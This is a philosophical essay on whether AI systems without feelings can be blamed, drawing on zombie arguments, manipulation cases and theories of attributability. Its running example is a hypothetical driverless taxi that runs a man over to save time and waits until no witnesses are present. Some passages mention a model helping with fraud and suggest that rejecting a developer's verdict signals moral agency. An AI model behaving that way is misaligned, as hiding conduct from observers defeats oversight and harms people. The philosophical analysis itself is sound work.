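Hatcher thinks Levy's requirement that the fact in question guide what the person does is too strict. In a case adapted from Levy, Zac takes a bag that he believes belongs to a poor widow. Her poverty, if anything, makes him hesitate, but he takes the bag anyway out of an unconscious wish to impress his dead father. Zac still seems to be to blame. Hatcher therefore requires only that a person act because of, or in spite of, a reason he is conscious of. An account of blame for indifference needs a change like this, since an indifferent person often knows a fact that ought to move him but doesn't.

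### Levy's zombie argument

Levy's case against requiring felt experience is short. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Zombies have no phenomenal consciousness.
2. Zombies can do everything that we can do.
3. We can do whatever is enough for moral responsibility, such as weighing reasons and controlling ourselves.
4. So zombies can do whatever is enough for moral responsibility.
5. So moral responsibility doesn't require phenomenal consciousness.

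Levy doesn't say in step 3 what is enough for responsibility. He doubts that anyone is responsible for anything, but his doubts concern luck rather than consciousness. He needs zombies to be possible, though not to exist. Some philosophers deny that they are possible, because they think that anything that functioned just as we do would have feelings too.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that any existing machine is to blame for anything. A zombie can behave and reason like someone who consoles a friend or regrets a career, whereas Tesber only drives people to the station. If Levy is right, we can't excuse the taxi simply because it feels nothing, but the argument removes at most that one objection to blaming it.

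### Madva's reply

Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, argues that step 2 assumes what Levy is trying to prove. For philosophers who follow Strawson, being responsible involves being able to take part in exchanges of resentment, gratitude, guilt and forgiveness. Madva thinks these attitudes consist partly of feelings, such as the sting of being blamed. If so, zombies can't do much of what these exchanges involve, such as resent someone, even though they can say "I'll never forgive you".

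Levy can't easily dismiss this, because he has written elsewhere that the kind of responsibility he means is tied to whether reactive attitudes are appropriate. Madva points out that Levy would probably have to deny that such attitudes necessarily involve feeling.

Madva finds it absurd, and almost psychologically impossible, to blame a zombie wholeheartedly while knowing for certain that it can't feel anything in response. One might congratulate a zombie to encourage it to behave well, but it is hard to see how it could deserve the praise. He also thinks zombies lack the standing to hold anyone responsible, since they feel no resentment and don't care how others regard them. They don't even have "qualitatively good or ill wills" for the rest of us to care about.

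Madva accepts that we would find it very hard to treat zombies this way. They would act hurt if told they had no inner lives, and we would sooner doubt the scientist who said so. He adds that people have often unjustly denied that other human beings had the full range of feelings. But if we could establish beyond doubt that certain beings were zombies, he thinks we should take the objective attitude towards them and manage them rather than resent them.

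His point about zombies as blamers has little bearing on Tesber, because whether a taxi could properly resent a cyclist for cutting in front of it is a separate question from whether it was ruthless to the man in the lane. His point about targets of blame is more relevant, and he supports it with two imaginary cases.

### Vera and Zed

Vera functions like anyone else, but her moral feelings are reversed. Blame gives her the warm feeling that others get from praise, and praise hurts. None of this shows, because she apologises and looks downcast at the usual moments. Madva's intuition is that Vera is less responsible than other people for acting badly. He thinks we should resent her less for her failures and admire her more for her successes.

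The case is hard to imagine, as Madva acknowledges, because pleasure and pain are so closely connected with what we pursue and avoid. It is also unclear why we should admire Vera more. If she really functions as we do, the pain of being praised never makes her hesitate to do something praiseworthy, so she doesn't find behaving well any harder than we do, even though she suffers more for it.

Suppose Vera lies to her brother about their mother's will and keeps his share. She knows what she is doing, and she wants the money. When he finds out, he shouts at her, and she enjoys it. We might doubt that she is accountable in the usual way, either because we think his anger can't serve its purpose or because we think someone with such feelings never had a fair chance to develop a conscience. But the lie was just as greedy as it would have been if his anger had hurt her. Vera's feelings about how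 people respond to her seem to matter much more to accountability than to attributability.

Madva considers the case of Zed, an ordinary man who has short spells in which he feels nothing but behaves as usual. With tears in his eyes, Zed tells you that words can't express how sorry he is. You later learn that he was having one of these spells. Madva asks whether you would feel cheated and want to have the conversation again, and he doubts that Zed apologised at all.

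Many people would feel cheated, but the reason may be particular to apologies. We expect an apology to express remorse, so we doubt its sincerity if the remorse was missing. Most actions don't depend on feeling in this way. If Zed had repaid you a hundred pounds during the same spell, you wouldn't ask him to pay again. And if he had stolen the money, knowing that it was yours and that you needed it, feeling nothing at the time would be a poor excuse.

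Madva could accept this last point. He doubts that meriting praise or blame for an action always requires some particular feeling. But he distinguishes being responsible for a particular action from being a responsible agent at all, and he suspects that only a being with the capacity for feeling can be a responsible agent. Zed has this capacity even when he is numb, so he could be to blame for the theft. A zombie never has it, and perhaps Tesber doesn't either.

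This distinction keeps the theft case from counting against Madva's view, but it also weakens the support he gets from Zed's apology. The apology shows at most that a feeling can matter to one sort of act, not that a being without any feelings could never be to blame. For that, Madva relies mainly on the point that a zombie might not understand what it does to people. He asks how it could be to blame for hurting your feelings if it doesn't know what feelings are.

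### What people say about an unfeeling robot

Madva admits that he appeals to intuition as much as Levy does. His broader aim is to show that neither side can avoid it. He also cites evidence that most people share his intuition, from experiments that Shepherd (2014) reports in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*.

In the third experiment, 179 adults read about Sal, a humanoid machine that looks, talks and acts just like a person. Sal sees a man leave his wallet on a café table, and either returns it or steals it. Some participants read that machines like Sal feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. Others read that they do none of these things, even when they say "Ouch!". On a scale from 1 to 6, participants' average agreement that Sal acted of his own free will was 4.98 when he was conscious and 2.97 when he wasn't. Whether he stole the wallet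 or returned it made no significant difference. Shepherd says answers about moral responsibility and about praise and blame followed the same pattern.

This result supports Madva less than it seems to, because the description of the unconscious Sal took away conscious deliberation as well as feelings. Participants also tended to deny that he had decided to do anything. Some may have imagined a machine that carries out instructions without considering them. Levy wouldn't hold such a machine responsible either, so the result doesn't show whether the missing feelings or the missing deliberation mattered to participants. A better test would describe a Sal who thinks carefully about whether to steal the wallet but feels nothing. Some participants also had trouble with the story itself. Of the 94 who rated whether an unconscious machine could behave just like a human being, 26 tended to think that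 the idea made no sense.

Shepherd's second experiment gives a different impression. Participants read about Jim, who has no conscious control over his left hand. After he loses a bet, that hand punches the winner, Larry, on the nose. Some participants read that Jim loves fighting and has "KILL" tattooed on his fist, while others read that he is a peaceful man who gives money to pacifist organisations. Neither group thought that Jim had punched Larry of his own free will, but people tended to agree that the violent Jim deserved blame (an average rating of 4.23, compared with 3.20 for the peaceful Jim).

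So people sometimes blame a man for an act that fits his character even when they think he didn't act freely. Shepherd suspects that the description of the violent Jim made participants want to blame him and that this biased their answers. That may be right, but participants may also have been judging whether the punch was attributable to Jim, since a punch he would have been glad to throw reflects his character more than one that would have horrified him.

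### Building a moral agent without feelings

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) asks us to imagine helping to build a robot that is a moral agent without giving it any felt experience. She argues that it could still have four capacities that moral agency requires.

One relevant capacity is the capacity to act, which involves having beliefs, desires and intentions. In Semler's example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything to her. Similarly, a teacher can want a marker pen without any feeling of wanting. Only someone who holds a feeling-based theory of desire is likely to object to this.

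The robot would also need moral concepts, and some of these seem to involve feeling. Pain is the hardest case. Semler replies that we can think about pain from the inside or from the outside. From the outside, a robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. She says that we use this outside concept too when we think about someone else's pain.

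Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp the idea of moral wrongness without moral emotions. He compares an unfeeling agent with a blind woman who has a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She can say which things are red, but he thinks she can't grasp how colours affect people's moods. Semler answers that the woman can learn that blue calms people, and even why it does. Semler also thinks it is far too strict to say that the woman lacks the concept of red.

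The robot must also respond to moral reasons. It has to notice what matters morally, count it for or against an action, and change its decision when the reasons change. Suppose Aleks can take a short path home and injure a bystander, or take a longer one and injure nobody. He can count the injury against the short path without feeling anything. Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent has to "feel the pull" of a reason. But people often decide without feeling a pull, and sometimes they have to resist one that comes from fear or self-interest.

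The last capacity is moral understanding. Semler uses Alison Hills's account, on which someone understands why an act is wrong if she can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give one in her own words, and apply the same reasoning to new cases. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. A zombie that had injured someone could explain why this was wrong and offer to compensate the victim.

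Véliz replies that we don't need to have felt every kind of pain, but we do need some idea of what pleasure and pain are like. Semler thinks our own experience matters less than this suggests. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is one, and we know it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though we can't imagine what it feels.

This is the least convincing part of Semler's case. Someone who has never been a refugee has probably been frightened and homesick, and anyone who worries about octopuses has felt pain. She grants that the people in her examples all have some felt experience, and that her claim about beings with none is partly speculative. A robot could learn from us that pain is bad, much as a man who has always been deaf could learn from reviews that a concert was superb. He would know that it was, and he could explain which passages the critics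 admired and why, but one might hesitate to say that he understood what was so good about it.

The philosopher Preston Werner thinks feeling is a source of moral knowledge. Shepherd and Levy describe his example, in which two people see youths pouring petrol over a cat. Norma is horrified, but Pathos, who has a disorder of empathy, is not. Werner thinks Norma literally sees that this is bad and Pathos doesn't. Even if Werner is right, Pathos could still work out that burning a cat is cruel, though perhaps more slowly than Norma.

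Semler thinks her opponents must now explain why only felt experience makes moral understanding possible, though she doesn't claim to have settled the matter. She also concedes that her argument doesn't undermine theories that put emotions at the centre of responsibility, like Strawson's. So she has an answer to Madva's doubts about whether a zombie could understand what it does, but not to his view that responsibility consists partly in feeling.

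### Blame that aims at guilt

Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, raises a version of each of these worries. He says that an unfeeling care robot could follow the rules of good care without understanding why they are good. People know from experience how much misery rudeness and indifference can cause.

Bernáth's other argument concerns the purpose of blame. Suppose you reproach a woman who has treated you badly. She agrees that you have every reason to be angry and promises to act better, but says she feels neither shame nor guilt. Bernáth thinks you would be baffled and would wonder whether there had been any point in blaming her. If the purpose of blame is to make people feel guilty, there seems to be no point in blaming something that can't feel guilt.

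A reviewer pointed out that we blame the dead, although we can no longer make them feel anything. Bernáth answers that somebody could have punished them while they were alive. This answer allows us to blame dead tyrants but not machines. However, it also means that blame can be appropriate when there is no prospect of anyone feeling guilty.

Bernáth uses "moral blame" to mean a hostile attitude towards a wrongdoer, which includes at least a preference that she feel remorse. He therefore doesn't count every negative moral judgment as blame. Altehenger and colleagues claim only that disapproval of Tesber is fitting, and disapproval requires no hostility.

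Bernáth spends most of his paper attacking what he calls the Extension Argument, which he finds in the work of Daniel Dennett and Jaap Hage. According to this argument, science gives felt experience no role in causing behaviour, so it can't be a relevant difference between people and advanced machines. We should therefore hold either responsible if doing so has good results overall. Holding machines responsible might have good results, and on this view they are responsible if it does.

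Bernáth finds the argument unstable. It requires giving up the widely shared moral conviction that experience matters to responsibility, but it relies on moral convictions that are much more disputed. If a lack of scientific evidence is enough to show that experience causes nothing, it should also be enough to show that experience doesn't exist. But many consequentialists measure good results by pleasure and suffering, which would then not exist either. And nobody can predict the overall effects of such a large change in how we treat machines.

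These are good objections, and the argument also makes Schlick's mistake of inferring from blame's usefulness that it is fitting. But they don't affect the argument about Tesber, which doesn't depend on whether feelings cause anything or whether blaming taxis has good results. Bernáth suggests that those who want to hold unfeeling machines responsible could instead argue, in the spirit of Strawson, that if people came to blame machines spontaneously, the practice itself would make the machines responsible. He isn't sure this would work, because people who seriously blamed a machine might have to think of it as conscious.

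Antill (2024) argues in *Robots and reactive attitudes* that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems could be appropriate objects of reactive attitudes such as love even if they aren't conscious, and that they would therefore deserve moral concern. If he is right, Madva is wrong to think that only the objective attitude suits a being that feels nothing. But Antill's claim is about how we should treat such systems. It doesn't follow that we could blame them, since we can love something without supposing that it could wrong us, as parents love a newborn baby.

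In *Consciousness ain't all that* (2024), Levy argues that many philosophers who base a being's moral standing on its felt experience beg the question, as Madva had said of him. He also argues that we should take seriously the possibility that moral standing depends on how a being functions.

### Feeling and the three senses of responsibility

The argument that blame requires felt experience is strongest for accountability. When we resent an offender, we seem to demand that she feel the seriousness of what she did. A penalty is also hardly a punishment if the one who receives it doesn't mind, as Sparrow said of dismantling the aircraft. In the cases of Vera and the woman who feels no guilt, blame fails to have its usual effect on the person blamed.

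It is less clear whether answerability requires inner experience. A zombie could tell you why it acted, try to justify itself, and admit that its reasons were bad. Madva wonders whether it would know what a reason is if it has no idea what it is like to take something as a reason. But if it can weigh considerations, respond to objections and change its mind, as Semler describes, it is hard to say what it would fail to do when asked for a justification.

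For attributability, Madva's crucial claim is that zombies have no "qualitatively good or ill wills". If he means only that a zombie's will has no felt quality, this is true by definition, and Levy would agree. If he means that a zombie can't be indifferent or cruel, he needs a reason to think that indifference and cruelty consist partly in feelings. Someone who thinks that caring is a disposition to feel has such a reason. Shepherd and Levy sketch another possibility, that what a person notices, and how good or bad it seems to her, might itself reflect on her morally, but they add that such a theory still needs working out.

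Madva says that when he tries to think of beings without any feelings as agents, he ends up seeing them as hydraulic systems, which deserve no more credit than ketchup does for leaving the bottle. But a being without feelings could still change its behavior when somebody is watching, which ketchup can't do. A zombie version of Travis would make the same calculation about his passengers and drive on. "Ruthless" seems to describe this driver well, and we might not withdraw the word on learning that he had felt nothing.

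Feeling could still matter indirectly to attributability through the test of nearby worlds, which depends on whether the agent could easily have had the missing desire. If Véliz is right that nobody can really grasp what suffering is without having felt anything, then an unfeeling machine could not easily have wanted to relieve suffering for its own sake. Under the test, its lack of that desire would then not help explain what it did.

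Tesber's case is easier because the desire it lacks is a desire to avoid killing people. Death is not a feeling, so a machine that has never felt anything might still understand that a man is alive and that he won't be if it drives on. A care robot that left a patient in pain all night to save electricity would be harder to blame, because it might have no idea what pain is.

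## Whether design or a lack of moral understanding exempts a system

A care robot with no idea what pain is might be exempt from blame for leaving a patient in agony, much as a toddler is. Some philosophers have proposed exemptions that would also cover Tesber, because engineers chose what the taxi wants, it may have no free will, and it may be unable to grasp that killing someone is wrong.

### Engineered values

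People who deny that machines can be responsible usually name something machines lack, such as emotions or consciousness, and roboticists reply that they will build it in. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), avoid this exchange by granting robots every capacity that moral agency could require, including the ability to reflect on their own values. They still think such a robot would not be responsible, because other agents engineered its character. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä 2019) repeats the argument and adds that if robots can't be moral agents, they also can't share responsibility for what a team of people and machines does.

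Hakli and Mäkelä rely on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann, a philosopher, works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous, or self-governing, and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant respect. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on how someone acquired her values, and Hakli and Mäkelä think robots acquired theirs in much the same way as Beth acquired her new ones.

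Hakli and Mäkelä argue that only some ways of shaping a person undermine autonomy, which is their answer to the objection that genes and upbringing made all of us what we are. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to have doubts, gives up nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist. They argue that robots can't change in this way. A robot can learn, but only with a built-in objective, which it apparently can't give up. Mele calls a value compelled if someone can't shed it and didn't bring about that inability herself. Tesber might learn to prefer airport trips to short city ones, but only because they pay better, and it could never stop pursuing profit.

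People also have desires they can't shed. Gudmunsen (2023) points out in *Artificial Moral Agency* that we have no choice about wanting sugar and salt. That doesn't excuse a man who steals a child's sweets. Hakli and Mäkelä can't dismiss such desires on the ground that evolution rather than an engineer produced them, because they say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent.

They could reply that he has other values, which he can revise and weigh against his craving. That seems right, but it changes the argument. The robot's problem would then be its limited ability to revise its values, which engineers might fix in the next model.

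### Professor Plum and Sweet Sally

Philosophers mostly use stories like Beth's to argue about determinism. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) describe a case by Derk Pereboom in which neuroscientists press a button just before Professor Plum considers what to do. This makes his reasoning so selfish that he decides to kill White, which he would not otherwise have done.

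1. Plum is not responsible for killing White.
2. Nothing relevant to responsibility distinguishes Plum from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are not responsible for what they do.

Pereboom supports the second step with three more cases. In the second case, the neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life, and in the third, he grows up in a selfish society that has the same effect on him. In the fourth, he becomes the same man through ordinary causes in a deterministic world. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between any case and the next, so if Plum is not responsible in the first, he isn't responsible in the last.

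Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, can reply with a hard line, that Plum is responsible, or a soft line, that he is excused because the neuroscientists did something to him that ordinary causes don't do. Michael McKenna defends the hard line by going through the series backwards. He thinks an open-minded person should be undecided about whether the ordinary Plum is responsible and, if the cases don't differ, should also be undecided about the Plum with the button.

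Two further cases from Mele show why the timing may matter. Sweet Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists replace her values with a killer's while she sleeps. The next day she murders her neighbour George. Ernie has never had a different character. The goddess Diana assembled the zygote he grew from, knowing that this would lead him to perform a certain action thirty years later.

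Tesber is more like Ernie than like Sally. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, because Gudmunsen reports that Mele thinks compatibilists should accept that Ernie is free and responsible. Mele also wrote that a devil could create someone with compelled values already in place. So he seems to think that being unable to change, rather than having a designer, threatens the autonomy of someone made from scratch.

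Some language models may be more like Sally. Suppose a company trains a model to be considerate, and a customer then retrains it in an afternoon to care only about sales. If the first training gave the model anything like a character, the customer has replaced it.

### Whether ruthlessness depends on its history

Altehenger and colleagues reply to Hakli and Mäkelä that the manipulation argument is usually about whether someone deserves harmful blame. Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* does describe the responsibility at issue as "basic desert" responsibility, which means deserving blame simply for what one did, regardless of any good the blame might do. Punishing Plum may well be unjust, but that doesn't affect a claim about attributability alone.

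If Hakli and Mäkelä mean attributability too, they have to say that an agent's conduct shows what the agent is like only if the agent controlled how it became that way. Altehenger and colleagues find this implausible. Travis, the human taxi driver, might be ruthless because of a terrible childhood or because evil neuroscientists manipulated him, but running a man over to save time is still ruthless. Similarly, Tesber had no control over its programming, but they think disapproval is fitting once it acts on its desires.

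This is persuasive about agents like Ernie and Tesber. We call a woman kind without asking where her kindness came from, and many kind people were born with an easy temperament. Sally is a harder case. Killing George was ruthless, but her sister might insist that it "wasn't Sally", and if attributability concerns a person's character, one day with somebody else's values may not be enough to make them hers. A defender could answer that Sally is ruthless now, and that her sister is mourning the person she used to be. This dispute doesn't affect Tesber, which had no earlier character for its ruthlessness to conflict with, but it might affect the retrained language model, which may have had one.

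### What each theory demands of a designer

Gudmunsen (2025) argues in *Designing responsible agents* that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility, but that some theories constrain designers much more severely than others. Gudmunsen's earlier doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*, examines the theories one by one and is stricter about which designed agents would qualify. A reader can work out from each theory roughly how it would constrain designers.

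Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson think an agent's history doesn't affect whether it is responsible, so a machine could be responsible whatever values its engineers gave it, provided it had the right inner structure. Frankfurt thinks a responsible agent identifies with the desires it acts on, roughly by having further desires about which desires to act on. Tesber wants profit but has no attitude to wanting profit, so it would fail this test. A drawback of the theory is that it implies Beth and Sally are responsible.

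John Martin Fischer holds that to be morally responsible, an agent must act from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the agent's own. As Gudmunsen explains, Fischer thinks this mechanism can be Plum's own if the neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life, but not if they manipulate him as an adult. Engineers could therefore choose a machine's first values without exempting it from responsibility, but changing those values later might exempt it. A company that changed its taxis' priorities in an overnight update would be manipulating them as the dean manipulated Beth.

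If a morally responsible agent must instead be able to shed its values, as Hakli and Mäkelä's argument suggests, engineers would have to build a taxi that could stop caring about the things they made it care about, such as its passengers' safety. A sensible manufacturer would probably put safety ahead of making the taxi morally responsible.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's theory places the most responsibility on designers. They think an agent is responsible for an action only if she is its causal source, roughly the factor on which the action most reliably depends. If you decide to go home and go, your decision is normally the causal source. It would not be if a kidnapper was going to take you there whatever you decided. On this theory, Diana is the causal source of what Ernie does, and a machine's designer is usually the causal source of what the machine does.

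Hannah Tierney and David Glick object that a distracted driver who crashes at a pothole is responsible for the crash even if the pothole is its causal source. Gudmunsen answers in the thesis that a causal source outside the agent removes responsibility only if it is the action of another agent. By this standard, no designed system that exists today is responsible. To build a responsible one, engineers would have to let programs evolve, so that selection rather than the designer's choices best explained the programs' behavior. Gudmunsen doubts that giving a machine randomly chosen desires would be enough, because the designer would still have written the list of desires to choose from.

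This makes a great deal depend on who or what changed someone. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm over her house gave her similar values, and who also kills her neighbour. Gudmunsen accepts that a storm that changed Beth in the same way would leave her autonomy intact, although brainwashers who produced the same change would have destroyed it. It is hard to believe that this difference matters even to accountability. As for attributability, Natalie's act was ruthless if Sally's was.

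### Free will

Many people would say that a taxi isn't responsible because it has no free will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that some AI systems could have it. List says an entity has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, it has more than one course of action open to it, and its goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does.

List argues that a computer can meet the second condition even if its program and the exact state of its circuits settle what it will do next, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. If we describe every circuit in Tesber as it enters the lane, only one thing can happen, but if we describe only its goals and what it has detected, it could drive on, stop or turn back. The same is true of a person and her brain cells. List thinks the description in terms of goals and options is the relevant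 one if it best explains what the system does.

A thermostat doesn't qualify, because we can explain its behavior just as well without saying that it "chooses" to turn on the heating. List says the same of a simple chess computer, whose moves follow from a fixed rule for each position. Tesber might be complicated enough to qualify, but this depends on whether engineers could explain its driving equally well without mentioning what it wants.

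List holds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Great apes probably have free will, but responsibility also requires moral agency, which includes the capacity for moral thought. List does not distinguish attributability from other kinds of responsibility, so we have to ask separately whether attributability requires free will.

It clearly needs the first and third conditions, since conduct can't express a motive that the agent lacks or that didn't affect what it did. The need for the second is less clear. When Martin Luther refused to take back his criticism of the Church, he is supposed to have said that he could "do no other". Daniel Dennett took this literally and still thought that Luther acted freely. List thinks Luther could have backed down but was unwilling to give up his values.

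Frankfurt invented a kind of case that tests this more sharply. Suppose the owner of Travis's taxi has hidden a device in it that will take over if Travis starts to brake. Travis doesn't know about the device, and he runs the man over for the same reason as before, so it is never triggered. He couldn't have saved the man, but he is just as ruthless. List could say that Travis was still able to *try* to brake. He was, but we call him ruthless because of what moved him, and it is hard to see what the ability to try adds. So attributability probably doesn't require free will in List's full sense, though any system whose behavior List would explain by its choices has alternatives anyway.

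Randomness doesn't make a manipulated agent responsible either. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, whom scientists manipulate in much the same way as Sally. Until the last moment, it is undetermined whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or pass out. She still doesn't seem responsible for the murder she commits.

Other accounts of free will require more. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, describe a popular account on which an agent acts freely if it can recognise and respond to the reasons for and against what it does, including moral ones. The agent need not deliberate, since someone who sees a child drowning and jumps straight in has still responded to a reason.

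Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why an AI system could not do this. They think the obstacle is that a responsible agent must be aware of *itself* as the one acting. If you don't know that you are ringing a bell, for example, you aren't ringing it intentionally. They say that whether a machine could have this awareness without being conscious depends on a theory of first-person thought that nobody has completed. They are writing about agents who are accountable or answerable and can deserve praise and blame, which requires more than attributability does.

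Tesber fails to meet the popular account's conditions for a simpler reason. It responds to fares, delays and witnesses, but it never treats the fact that a man will die as a reason against doing something. If attributability required an ability to respond to moral reasons, Tesber might be too indifferent for anyone to blame.

### JoJo and the psychopath

Susan Wolf accepted this sort of conclusion about a human being. In her story, a sadistic dictator brings up his son JoJo to be like him. As an adult, JoJo sends people to be tortured on a whim and is entirely happy with who he is. Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that his actions are wrong. On this view, his upbringing matters only because it impaired his moral understanding.

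R. Jay Wallace similarly thinks it is unfair to hold someone to moral demands unless he can grasp the reasons behind them and control his behaviour accordingly. Neil Levy applies this kind of argument to psychopaths. If a psychopath can't understand why other people's interests matter, he can't flout the reasons those interests give him, just as a tourist who walks across a grave because she takes it for a flower bed shows no contempt for the dead.

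Matthew Talbert, Gary Watson and David Shoemaker think a psychopath can still show contempt or cruelty. Unlike the tourist, he knows what he is doing. He can see that his victim is in pain and wants him to stop, and he carries on because her pain doesn't matter to him. He doesn't need the concept of a moral reason to treat her with contempt or cruelty.

Some of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish the kinds of responsibility. Wallace's point about fairness concerns accountability. According to Tollon, Shoemaker agrees that psychopaths are not accountable but thinks they are still responsible in the attributability and answerability senses. But Levy and Talbert still disagree about what a psychopath's conduct can express. Talbert seems to be right about cruelty, since a man who enjoys burning someone is cruel however little he understands about morality. Contempt is less clear,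 because despising a person's claims may require some idea that she has claims.

On Levy's view, Tesber is exempt. It may not be blameworthy on Talbert's view either, because it may understand even less than a psychopath does. A psychopath has hopes and dislikes of his own, and he knows that his victim has them too. Tesber could have learned to wait until nobody is watching simply because witnesses reduce its earnings, with no idea why they would object. To such a taxi, the man in the lane might be just an obstacle of a certain shape. But if Tesber knows that the man is alive, that he will die if it drives on, and that he is waving at it to stop, then it is much more like the psychopath than the tourist, and the argument for calling the psychopath callous applies to it too.

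### A system that can explain why killing is wrong

Many language models, by contrast, can explain in detail why it is wrong to run someone over and apply the same reasoning to new cases, which is roughly what moral understanding requires on Hills's account. If that is enough, Wolf would have to exempt JoJo but not these models.

The model may only be repeating what people have told it. Gudmunsen argues that many artificial systems can respond to moral reasons only by relying on someone else's moral judgment, and so are not responsible. Children also learn morality from others, but they eventually disagree with their parents about something and can say why. A model that could never do this would seem more like a messenger than a moral agent. It would be harder to deny that a model was a moral agent if it sometimes rejected its developer's verdict for a good reason.

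Another doubt is whether a system that discusses morality fluently can act on moral reasons as well as understand them, since Wallace requires both abilities. The two seem to be connected in Claude models, because Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model to give ethical advice also improved its own conduct, but the connection may not always hold.

A model may also fail to use the understanding it has, as GPT-5.5 seems to have done when it helped Marcus with his accounts in one run and refused in another. Such a failure doesn't exempt a person from blame, though a mere oversight might excuse them. Someone who can see that fraud is wrong and helps with it anyway is a standard example of a blameworthy person.

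Moral fluency therefore removes only one of the reasons for exempting a system. It also tends to make it harder to show that a system lacks good will, because a system that acts on the moral reasons it gives has at least some concern for what matters morally.

### Tollon's case for the objective attitude

Tollon would exempt both the taxi and the language model, at least for now. He considers Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility and concludes that the objective attitude is justified for each.

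On Shoemaker's account, conduct is attributable to an agent only if it expresses what the agent cares about or is committed to. If your usually considerate partner snaps at you after a terrible week at work, you don't think worse of his character, because the outburst doesn't reflect what he stands for. Tollon says that AI systems don't care about anything, and that any values they seem to stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them. On this view, blaming the system makes no more sense than blaming a car that won't start.

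Answerability requires judgment, and Tollon thinks an AI system can give a technical explanation of how it reached a result but can't justify the result. For example, a doctor may use a diagnostic program's output to choose a treatment, but the doctor makes the judgment. Tollon allows that a machine might usefully give simple answers, such as why a streaming service recommended a series, but he doesn't think this would make it morally answerable.

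When we hold someone accountable, our anger is a complaint that they didn't take our interests into account, and we expect them to be able to understand it. Anger at a phone is different, because the phone hasn't wronged its owner. Tollon argues that current AI systems can't weigh anyone's interests or take another person's perspective, so they can't show poor regard for anybody.

Tollon's argument about attributability is the weakest of the three. He claims that a system's values come from its designers, which repeats the argument from design, but JoJo's values came from his father and are still his own. He also claims that AI systems don't care, and whether that is true depends on what caring is. If it requires emotions, as Shoemaker thinks, Tollon may well be right. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, it requires only intrinsic desires, so Tollon would have to show that Tesber has no intrinsic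 desire for profit.

His account of answerability fits a diagnostic program better than a current language model. A language model can defend a decision, consider an objection and withdraw what it said. The reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to the decision, but that has to be checked case by case, and people also invent justifications afterwards.

Tollon's case is strongest for accountability. AI systems can weigh interests in a thin sense. For example, a program that selects people for a fraud investigation may give a numerical weight to wrongly accusing someone. But that doesn't enable the program to understand a complaint from the person it accused. A language model can discuss such a complaint and apologise for what it did, but it is much less certain whether the model appreciates that it has wronged somebody or only produces the right words.

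Even if Tollon is right about the attitude, his conclusion about attributability doesn't follow. Strawson's objective attitude rules out resentment, but it doesn't obviously rule out thinking badly of someone. A prison psychiatrist may no longer resent a patient, and may plan every meeting around what the patient is likely to do, but still believe that he is cruel.

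## What blaming a system achieves, and how people do it

Altehenger and Menges argue that blaming AI systems can be worthwhile, because much of what blame does for us doesn't depend on how its target responds. This matters when there seems to be no point in telling the target. A prison psychiatrist may think a patient cruel but see no point in telling him so, and the point of telling a driverless taxi is even harder to see. Altehenger and Menges don't assume that AI systems are blameworthy, and they leave open exactly what blame is. They use the word to cover shouting at someone, resenting him in silence and calmly unfriending him online.

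### What blame does for the people who blame

One traditional purpose of blame is retribution, which means making the guilty suffer as they deserve. Altehenger and Menges doubt that anyone's suffering is good in itself, and they don't see how blame could hurt a machine that feels nothing. They also think it far-fetched that AI systems generally have desires that blame would frustrate. A language model trained to please its users might be an exception, if it really wants their approval.

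Some people seem to want retribution against machines. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews research on the public desire to punish AI. In one experiment, people who found that a computer had given them an unfair share of money gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. In other studies, participants wanted to punish AI systems but expected punishment only to reform them, not to deter them or give them what they deserved. Ungless and colleagues fear a "satisfaction gap", in which victims stay dissatisfied whether a court punishes the machine or somebody in its place.

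Blame can also change how its target behaves. A machine that recognised blame and learned from it might respond better than people do, since we often get defensive and accuse somebody else. Engineers would have to build such machines, but Altehenger and Menges think blame has other uses that don't require them.

One use of blaming a system is to protest. Suppose a self-driving car puts its customers' speed ahead of pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians who condemn it are standing up for themselves, even if the car never registers their complaint, just as people protest against dictators who will never hear of it. Another use is to signal what one values. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, a diner who objects shows the customers it has kept waiting that she is on their side, and shows everyone else what she won't accept.

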